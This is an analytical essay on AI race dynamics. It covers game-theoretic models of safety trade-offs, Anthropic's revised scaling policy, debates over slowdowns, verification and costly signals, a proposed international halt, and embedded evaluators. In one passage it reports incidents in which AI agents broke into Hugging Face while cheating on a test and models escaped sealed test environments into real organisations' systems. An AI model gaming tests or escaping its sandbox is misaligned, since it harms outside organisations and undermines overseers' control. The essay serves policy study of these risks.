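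Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers s by a small amount ε, it raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), and if this exceeds 1, the teams take every precaution. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, each team chooses s = 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%.

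If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. The smaller its lead, the more safety it has to give up, because the second team could otherwise overtake it by taking more risk.

Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

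| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In the model, less enmity always makes the race safer, and having fewer teams usually does too. Surprisingly, the race is safest when the teams know nothing. This is awkward for A to E, who need to know something about one another's work to judge it. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make an agreement harder to reach.

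The model's findings have exceptions. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk, because a weak team that gambled is then less likely to win. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and the importance of skill (μ) at 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. When e and μ are both low, letting teams know everyone's capability, rather than only their own, can also reduce the risk. With two teams, e = 0.25 and μ = 0.5, it falls from 73% to 42%.

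Armstrong and his co-authors suggest merging teams and building trust between them, but merging every team would be difficult. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

A promise to share the prize would also help, if the teams believed it. In the two-team race with a 50% risk of disaster, suppose the winner must give the loser a quarter of its gains. Each team then gets 0.75 for winning and 0.25 for losing, which affects its choices as much as reducing e from 1 to 2/3. The risk falls to 25%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) starts from the same race model to study such promises by companies. The commitment problem applies to these promises too, unless a court or someone else can enforce them.

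### What the race model leaves out

The model rests on several assumptions, none of which is certain to hold for AI. The teams run one race with one winner, choose their safety levels once and know exactly how much risk they are taking. A disaster harms them all equally, each team feels the same enmity towards all the others, and safety always slows a team down.

Askell and her co-authors think that AI developers might compete indefinitely to stay ahead, rather than race to a finishing line. They also note that the second company to enter a market often does better than the first, because it can learn from the first one's research and mistakes. If that were true of AI, companies would have less reason to hurry.

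In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues found that when a race can be won soon, developers who ignore safety tend to win at society's expense, but in a longer race, society would sometimes benefit from more risk-taking. They therefore warned against regulating every race in the same way.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment with human participants. Its main finding is that those who fell behind were more inclined to develop unsafely. In the mathematical model, by contrast, a team with a big enough lead can take every precaution, because its rivals can't overtake it without taking more risk than is worthwhile. If real developers behave more like the participants, a wide gap may do less to prevent unsafe development than the model implies.

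Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence rather than a race to the bottom. Both outcomes follow from the model's assumptions about what countries or companies want, so neither is a forecast.

### Anthropic changes its pledge

The AI industry partly tested these ideas in 2026. Under its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which replaced this promise in February, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic follows some of the industry recommendations only if it is confident that other relevant developers are following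 them too, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic described easing its safety restrictions as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

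A party in an assurance game should behave this way when it doubts that the others will hold back. The behavior also resembles the race model, in which a leader takes more care when its lead is larger, if everyone can see who is ahead. But the company's explanation doesn't prove that the company is in an assurance game, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer to blame its rivals.

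One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called Anthropic's move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive", which seems right. If Anthropic had made only a conditional promise from the start, other companies would have known that its restraint depended on theirs. The episode is also a mild example of the commitment problem. Anthropic made the promise when pausing was a distant prospect, and because it had written the policy itself, it could rewrite it when competition intensified.

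Later in the year, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, without waiting for its rivals. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei called the delay substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up almost half its lead.

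That is some evidence that companies will make real sacrifices for safety. But Anthropic wanted much of the extra time to protect its model weights from theft, which also protects its business. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presented Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments and said self-regulation was not enough, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. OpenAI also made a sacrifice when it paused in September.

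### Those who want no slowdown

By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceXAI had all said they supported some form of slowdown, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). Meta had delayed its own Muse model for months, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected a coordinated slowdown. Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026) reports his argument that companies already have strong commercial and legal reasons to make their systems safe.

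In the table's terms, Zuckerberg thinks T is already low, because a company that rushes out an unsafe system will lose customers and face lawsuits. Such pressures work fairly well in some industries. Drug companies also want to reach the market first, but regulation, liability and the risk to their reputation discourage them from neglecting safety.

Askell and her co-authors argued in 2019 that the same pressures were weaker in AI, for several reasons. Customers can't easily tell how safe a complex model is, and even its developers may not know. Many of the people harmed may not be customers. A company also can't pay more in damages than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter it from risking an enormous disaster. AI companies have faced more regulation since then, but that last point still seems difficult to answer. Zuckerberg's argument applies much better to ordinary product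 faults than to a system that nobody can switch off.

President Trump objected to a slowdown for a different reason. He wrote that fears of AI endangering humanity were overblown and that "the only one that is happy about it is China". Later in September he said that the United States would not put on the brakes. His government still agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, so a government can reject a slowdown and accept some cooperation.

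Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, also wanted the United States to win the AI race, if it could do so safely. She proposed negotiating a freeze with China on training and releasing new models until both governments could make sure that humans would keep control of AI. Trump and Rice both treat China as a rival. They differ mainly over how dangerous the race is and whether the two countries could make a deal.

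### The case for competition

Some companies would refuse a joint arrangement because it would keep them behind their rivals. The Institute of Foundation Models, backed by the United Arab Emirates, develops open-source AI tools. David Bellamy, a research scientist there, told NPR that its model was about six months behind the leaders and that a freeze would let whoever had the strongest model dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, made a similar complaint about a privately coordinated slowdown. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies illegally agreed to slow development.

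The objection is sound, although these critics have commercial interests of their own. Suppose that A is ahead and D is behind. A freeze is worth 7 to A and only 1 to D, while an open race is still worth 2 to each. With T at 3, D should race whether or not A does, even if it trusts A completely. The freeze produces a total of 8 points, compared with 4 for the race, so A could give D three of its points and leave them with 4 each. A could offer money, shares in the joint project, or access to its models. D would need to be sure that A would keep providing these after D had fallen too far behind to catch up.

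Competition can also be good for everyone else. Companies in a price war might all want to stop, but customers get lower prices. Antitrust law exists partly to prevent companies from agreeing to end such contests. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes OpenAI's argument that competition encourages innovation, gives people more choice and helps prevent one organisation from becoming too powerful. This last benefit matters because a single project would be easier for a small group to take over, as Forethought's coup scenarios suggest. The race model leaves out this danger because it counts any working system as a success, whatever the winner does with it.

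A to E would look like a cartel to outsiders, especially if they used their keys to keep out a sixth company. An agreement limited to dangerous systems would be easier to defend, and the five could still compete on everything else. Askell and her co-authors likewise argue that companies can agree on a minimum level of safety and still compete in research.

Competition also doesn't reliably prevent a monopoly. Askell and her co-authors cite research suggesting that long races in research and development tend to end with one entrenched leader. If so, a race may only postpone a monopoly, and the eventual winner will have faced pressure to cut corners.

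The strongest reason to race is that somebody worse might otherwise win. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that refusing to build AI may leave it to authoritarian powers, although he also thinks building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic has responded with what he calls a race to the top, in which a careful company's success pressures others to copy its safety practices. He acknowledges that this works best for the company in the lead and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

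thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's strategy encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that a company could set an example from second place. Whether the strategy is worthwhile depends on how much safety Anthropic's example adds and how much time its progress takes away, and nobody has good measurements of either. The answer to the argument about authoritarian powers also depends on how far ahead they would be if democratic countries slowed down. A six-week delay matters little to a country with a year's lead and a great deal to one with a month's.

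### When both sides could lose

So far, T has been a fixed number. In reality, each party has to guess what winning would be worth, and that depends heavily on whether the winner could control its system.

Go back to the prisoner's dilemma, with 6 points for racing alone. Suppose that if anyone races, there is some chance of a disaster that leaves everybody with 0, which is no worse than losing the race. Joint restraint is safe and still worth 4 to each. A's best choice now depends on how likely it thinks the disaster is:

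| Chance of disaster if anyone races | Value of racing alone | Value if both race | Trust A needs to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 2 | No amount is enough |
| 20% | 4.8 | 1.6 | No amount is enough |
| 40% | 3.6 | 1.2 | 75% |
| 50% | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 0.4 | 12.5% |

Competitor A wants to win even if its rival D holds back, unless the chance of disaster is above one in three. A then prefers that both hold back, and only needs enough trust that D will too.

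If A thinks a disaster would be far worse than losing, a much smaller chance of disaster is enough to justify holding back. If each party would lose 100 points in a disaster and the risk is 5%, racing alone is worth 0.7 points to A, and A should hold back if it is at least 37% confident that D will too. Two parties with the same technology and the same ambitions can disagree about whether to join only because one thinks the risk is negligible and the other thinks it is 5%.

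Some developers have said they would stop building advanced AI under certain conditions. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that every frontier lab should be willing to forgo superintelligence if building it meant surrendering humanity's control over the future. But each company would decide for itself when to stop, probably with a great deal of money at stake.

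Fear of disaster can also make a party race harder if it fears its rival's system more than its own. Suppose A thinks its own system would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster and D's would have a 50% chance. If D is going to race anyway, and joining in would give A an even chance of finishing first, A expects to reduce the risk from 50% to 30% by racing. D may believe the same about its own system and A's. Both then race because each thinks this makes a disaster less likely, though at least one of them must be wrong.

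Competitors may refuse to share control even when most of them see the danger. Suppose four of five competitors put the chance of disaster at 50%, but the fifth puts it at zero. The fifth will race. The other four can predict this, so they have little reason to hold back unless they can stop the fifth or change its mind. To change its mind, they would need evidence it trusts, and it has good reason to suspect any safety test that a competitor has run.

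## How competitors can come to trust one another

A competitor that sees no danger might believe the result of a safety test if it had run the test itself, or had watched someone it trusted run it. In this way, checking can often substitute for trust. But rivals also need to believe some things about one another that nobody can check, and those require other evidence.

### What A has to believe about D

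Suppose A is deciding whether to hold back if D promises to do the same. A's most obvious doubt is about D's intentions, since D may be waiting for a chance to race ahead. Inspectors can't observe what D's leaders intend, but they can monitor its data centres, and the more of D's conduct A can see, the less A has to care what D wants. Even so, D could behave well for years while planning to cheat once it has more to gain.

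D may also mean what it says but fail to do it. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's Claude models got out of test environments that were supposed to be sealed and into the systems of real organisations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes both as actions that the developers did not intend, so a rival who was certain of both companies' good faith would have been no safer. California has since sued OpenAI, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleges 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

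Competence is easier to test than good faith. A could give D's evaluators 20 small models, ten of them with faults that A had planted, and see which ones they flagged. Evaluators who normally miss half of such faults would find all ten only about once in a thousand attempts. This test is less informative about future systems, because A can only plant faults that somebody has already thought of. A could also pay people to try to break into D's data centre.

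A also has to worry about who will run D next. In 2015 Iran agreed with six other countries, including the United States, to limit its nuclear programme. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but in 2018 a new American president pulled the United States out of the agreement. A can find out whether D's promise is a treaty, a statute or a company policy, and how many people would have to agree to change it, but not who those people will be in ten years. A shared key helps more than a promise because D's next leader still won't be able to use the technology alone.

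Checking can replace most of the trust A would otherwise need in the lock. Engineers can read the designs, sample the chips and try to break in. A still has to trust the inspectors and hope that nobody has found a flaw and kept quiet about it.

### Concessions that a cheat would avoid

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd treats trust as a belief about what the other side wants. One rival trusts another if it thinks the other would rather return cooperation than exploit it, as in an assurance game. Promises are poor evidence of this, because a rival that meant to race would make them too. A costly signal is better evidence because it requires a sacrifice that a trustworthy rival would accept and an untrustworthy one usually would not.

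Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by half a million troops and withdraw several tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A Soviet leader who planned to attack the West could have made speeches about peace without weakening his forces, but he would have wanted to keep those tanks.

To see how much a concession can achieve, suppose A thinks there is a 0.5 chance that D is trustworthy. D then makes a concession that 90% of trustworthy parties would make, but only 30% of untrustworthy ones. A's trust should rise to

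0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

That exceeds the 2/3 threshold in the assurance game where a lone racer gets 3 points. If D has the chance to make the concession and doesn't, A's trust should fall to 0.125.

The result depends on how differently trustworthy and untrustworthy parties behave. If 80% of untrustworthy parties would also make the concession, A's trust rises only to 0.53. The result also depends on A's initial trust. If that is 0.2, one concession of the original kind raises it to 0.43, and a second concession raises it to 0.69. The second has this effect only if it gives A new information, and a cheat that had planned from the start to make both concessions would reveal nothing more by making the second.

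A trustworthy competitor D may still race if it doesn't trust its rival A. If A is 75% sure that D is trustworthy, and 80% sure that a trustworthy D would trust A enough to hold back, then A can be only 60% sure that D will hold back. A therefore has to signal its own trustworthiness too.

A concession must be too risky for a party that plans to cheat, but safe enough for an honest party to make before it trusts anyone. D might admit inspectors to its largest data centre before the others do. It might deposit $5 billion that the other four could seize if it broke the agreement, or give A a stop key to one of its own systems, as in the exchange that Critch and Krueger describe.

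Concessions may be weaker evidence of trustworthiness with advanced AI than they were with tanks. If D thinks the winner will dominate the world, it can give up a great deal to lull its rivals and still come out ahead. The 30% is a guess, because nobody has observed enough AI races to know what share of untrustworthy parties would make a given concession.

### How checking reduces the trust needed

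Trust alone is not enough in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, because a side that trusts its rival to hold back still gets more by racing (6 points) than by holding back too (4 points). If both race, each gets 2 points, and a side that holds back while its rival races gets nothing.

Suppose inspectors catch a lone racer with probability 0.8, and it then loses 5 points. The expected penalty is 4, so racing alone is worth 6 − 4 = 2. If A thinks D will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p to A. Racing is worth 2p + 2(1 − p) = 2, whatever p is. A should therefore hold back if p is at least 1/2.

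More generally, the trust that A needs is 2 divided by the expected penalty, and an expected penalty below 2 is useless:

| Chance of detection | Penalty | Value of racing alone | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 5 | No amount is enough |
| 50% | 5 | 3.5 | 80% |
| 80% | 5 | 2 | 50% |
| 80% | 2 | 4.4 | No amount is enough |
| 80% | 10 | −2 | 25% |
| 20% | 20 | 2 | 50% |

A heavy penalty can make up for poor detection only if it is believable. A penalty of 20 may not be, because D may be too strong to punish by the time anyone catches it. A deposit avoids this problem, since the others already have the money.

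The calculation assumes a penalty only for a party that races while its rival holds back. If an outside authority punished every racer, even when all of them raced, A would expect −2 from racing against a racer and 0 from holding back. A should then hold back, no matter what it thinks of D. The American government could perhaps impose such a penalty on American companies, but the United States and China have no such authority above them.

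Inspections also provide evidence. If inspectors would catch a cheat 80% of the time and never accuse an honest party, one clean inspection raises A's trust from 0.5 to 0.83, which is more than the concession did. A second visit to the same buildings may add very little, though, because it would also miss a secret data centre located elsewhere.

Real inspectors also raise false alarms. Suppose nine parties in ten are honest, and inspectors wrongly accuse 10% of honest parties. Only 47% of the violations they report would be real. A to E should therefore follow an alarm with a closer inspection before imposing a penalty, because a false alarm could otherwise start the race they are trying to prevent.

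### A halt led by the United States and China

An agreement between governments would have to work with very little trust. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). MIRI considers superintelligence an extinction risk, and the agreement would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades, while people continued to use existing AI.

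Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its Executive Council. If both must consent to any change in the rules, the arrangement is 2-of-2, and all other countries would live under rules they can't veto. Scher and colleagues want few parties to hold a veto so that the coalition can adapt quickly. They expect most other countries to join because of American and Chinese influence, access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, sanctions.

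The agreement sorts training runs by the number of computing operations they use:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | Coalition authorities must approve and monitor it |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the limit allows, and MacAskill's plan for a joint project would let members train models with a thousand times the limit without the project's approval.

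To enforce the limits, coalition governments would find existing chips, track new ones and monitor their use. They would combine factory records, intelligence, electricity readings, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each chip did 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach 10^24 operations, but only a week to reach 10^22. The rule would therefore do much more to prevent prohibited runs than to catch smaller runs made without the required approval.

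Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. The United States and China could also each verify compliance by their own methods, so neither would have to believe the other's reports. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary declarations of chips because each government would assume the other was hiding some.

The most unusual part of the agreement is its restrictions on research. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. At that rate, after four years a training run of about 1.2 × 10^22 operations would match one of 10^24 today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most language models, may by itself have saved about two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that advances general AI and to check compliance by interviewing researchers, who they estimate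 number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors would also check approved training runs for unfamiliar methods, as signs of forbidden research.

Restrictions on algorithm research seem harder to verify than a limit on chips. A new algorithm fits in someone's head, and a government that wanted to cheat could employ the researcher who discovered it. The restrictions might slow secret research considerably by cutting researchers off from colleagues and large computers, but A could rarely be sure that D was doing none.

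If a country violated the agreement, the others would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then disrupt the project. How far they would go is uncertain, especially against a nuclear power.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Verification could leak secrets, the monitoring powers could help authoritarian governments, and the United States would give up its lead. Because the chips would still exist, a country that openly quit might need little time to build something dangerous. New methods could make large training runs less important. Leaders might also suspect a secret project and have to choose between tolerating that risk and abandoning the agreement and racing. Scher and colleagues think the plan would have been technically sufficient in late 2025, but it lacked political support.

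One proposal is to begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, which would let each government make smaller concessions while it learned how the other behaved. This would take time, though, and the limits would become harder to enforce as more chips spread.

### Whether members would stay

Even an agreement with good inspectors can collapse if members would do better to leave. Aarne and Petrie use game theory to study whether states would stay in agreements enforced by tamper-resistant chips. They conclude that a comprehensive agreement could remain stable under reasonable assumptions about what states want and how likely a catastrophe is.

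A simpler calculation with invented numbers shows why those assumptions matter. Suppose a state values dominating the world at 100, staying in a working agreement at 60, and either a catastrophe or domination by a rival at 0. Without a risk of catastrophe, a 70% chance of dominating makes breaking out of the agreement worth 70, so the state leaves. If it thinks breaking out also brings a 20% chance of catastrophe, the value falls to 56, and it stays. The state remains in the agreement only if it puts that risk at about 14% or higher.

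Fear of the other members can still lead the state to leave. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that someone else will break out first and win, staying is worth only 54, and it should leave even though it would prefer the agreement to last. Early warning makes staying more attractive. If inspections give the others time to respond, and this cuts the state's chance of winning from 70% to 40%, the state should stay even if it doesn't believe the catastrophe could happen.

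This sort of model treats a state as a single person who decides once and knows the odds. A real government may be divided, or led by someone who expects to lose power and so has little to lose by gambling. The leading state also gives up more than the others by staying in the agreement, so it could have reason to leave even when the other four members do not.

### Trusting the other side to sabotage you

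Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states can restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that seems close to giving one of them dominance. A rival might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and later attack power stations or data centres. If every state expects this, none gains much by trying to dominate. They call the situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

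For this to work, A only has to believe that D would defend its own interests, not that D is good or honest. If sabotage had an even chance of leaving a lone racer with nothing, the value of racing alone would fall from 6 to 3, which would turn the prisoner's dilemma back into an assurance game.

But D has to know that the project exists and how far it has got. Satellites can easily spot a large data centre but not an improved algorithm inside it. An AI project also becomes more dangerous by degrees, without a clear event like a missile launch, so D might attack too late or attack a harmless project too early. An attack may delay A by only a few months, particularly if A has backed up its weights. And A might treat the bombing of a data centre as the start of a war.

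Supporters can reply that nuclear deterrence never had perfectly clear lines either, and that a serious risk of losing an expensive project may be enough to discourage it. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want states to discuss in advance which projects they would find threatening and how they would escalate, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. These measures would help but require some of the communication and openness that the threat was supposed to make unnecessary. The threat seems most useful as a backup in case a state refuses to admit an inspector.

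When more than two sovereign states can sabotage one another's projects, each effectively has a veto. If A is developing a harmless system, and B, C, D and E each have an independent 10% chance of mistaking it for a bid for dominance, there is a 34% chance that at least one will attack. A group of states could reduce this danger by making one another's projects easy to stop without violence, for instance with kill switches like those MacAskill proposes for his nine founders. They would still need a way to deal with projects outside the group.

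### What AI companies have let outsiders check

By December 2026 the leading American developers had begun to offer more than public statements. Signing a public letter, such as "Pacing the Frontier" in July, carries little risk, so it is weak evidence of who would hold back. In his September essay, Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators in Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Actually granting this access is stronger evidence, because it can expose trade secrets and embarrassing failures.

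Anthropic began to give such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and with Accenture, a consulting company. Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate. Accenture's position is more awkward than METR's because, as Tom's Guide points out, Anthropic funds its evaluation work directly and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer while doing other significant business with it.

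OpenAI announced its own pilot on 16 November with four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will examine the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

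This is less than an employee could see. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

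In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. He reports that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may remove confidential information from the reports, but it may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

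Under the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo kept the right to explain publicly what limited its work. A rival reading the report can then tell areas where Apollo found no problems from areas that nobody was allowed to examine.

OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. According to a CNBC report reposted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI disputed their account and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less, and evaluators will find it hard to measure how much is being withheld.

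If either company ended its evaluators' access, the main harm would be to its reputation, since neither has announced a fine or a deposit. The evaluators also have no power to stop a training run. Still, METR now works inside both companies, so the two rivals have something close to a common inspector. Each could learn from METR's published findings whether the other was being careful, without seeing the other's secrets. To support a joint slowdown, METR would need comparable access at both companies and would have to check whatever they had agreed to limit.

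### An accord with deadlines and no penalties

The White House accord of 29 September covers more companies but requires less of each. Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator checks both, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. The one-page document doesn't name the auditors, set detailed standards for what they must test, or assign a federal agency to supervise them.

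At first, therefore, it would have been hard to tell whether a company had broken the accord. That became easier on 3 December, when the signatories met administration officials and agreed on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they are to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. By the end of January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they aim for the board committee to have met by then. In January, rivals will be able to see who has hired an auditor, but hiring a careless auditor would also meet the deadline.

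A company that missed the dates would face no penalty under the accord, though it might face one under existing law if it had misled the public. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is already investigating several AI companies. Such enforcement would punish a company for false claims about its safety controls but not for racing ahead, because the accord contains no promise to slow down.

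### Washington and Beijing

Besides the channel for reporting AI incidents, Trump and Xi agreed in September on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before the two leaders met again, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He said one purpose of the dialogue was to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

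The leaders met at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, and that the two sides still had to settle the details of the incident channel. Trump told the summit that AI needed careful management, but that the United States would oppose any "globalist regulation" of it.

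Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. Under that promise, a machine should never hold the only launch key. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no inspectors and no penalty. The promise would be very difficult to verify, because an observer outside a command centre can't tell whether an officer weighed a decision or just approved what the software recommended, and neither country is likely to let the other's inspectors inside.

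Neither government is relying on the other's goodwill. In the week of the summit, the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington wants to avoid accidents but still intends to win. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

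A government that abandoned the dialogue would lose some information and goodwill, but that loss is small compared with the military and economic value both governments attach to AI. Talking is still useful in an assurance game, where a false rumour of a secret project could start a race. The incident channel could also provide credible evidence of good faith, because a government that reported a serious accident the other side would never have discovered would be revealing a secret that a cheat would keep.
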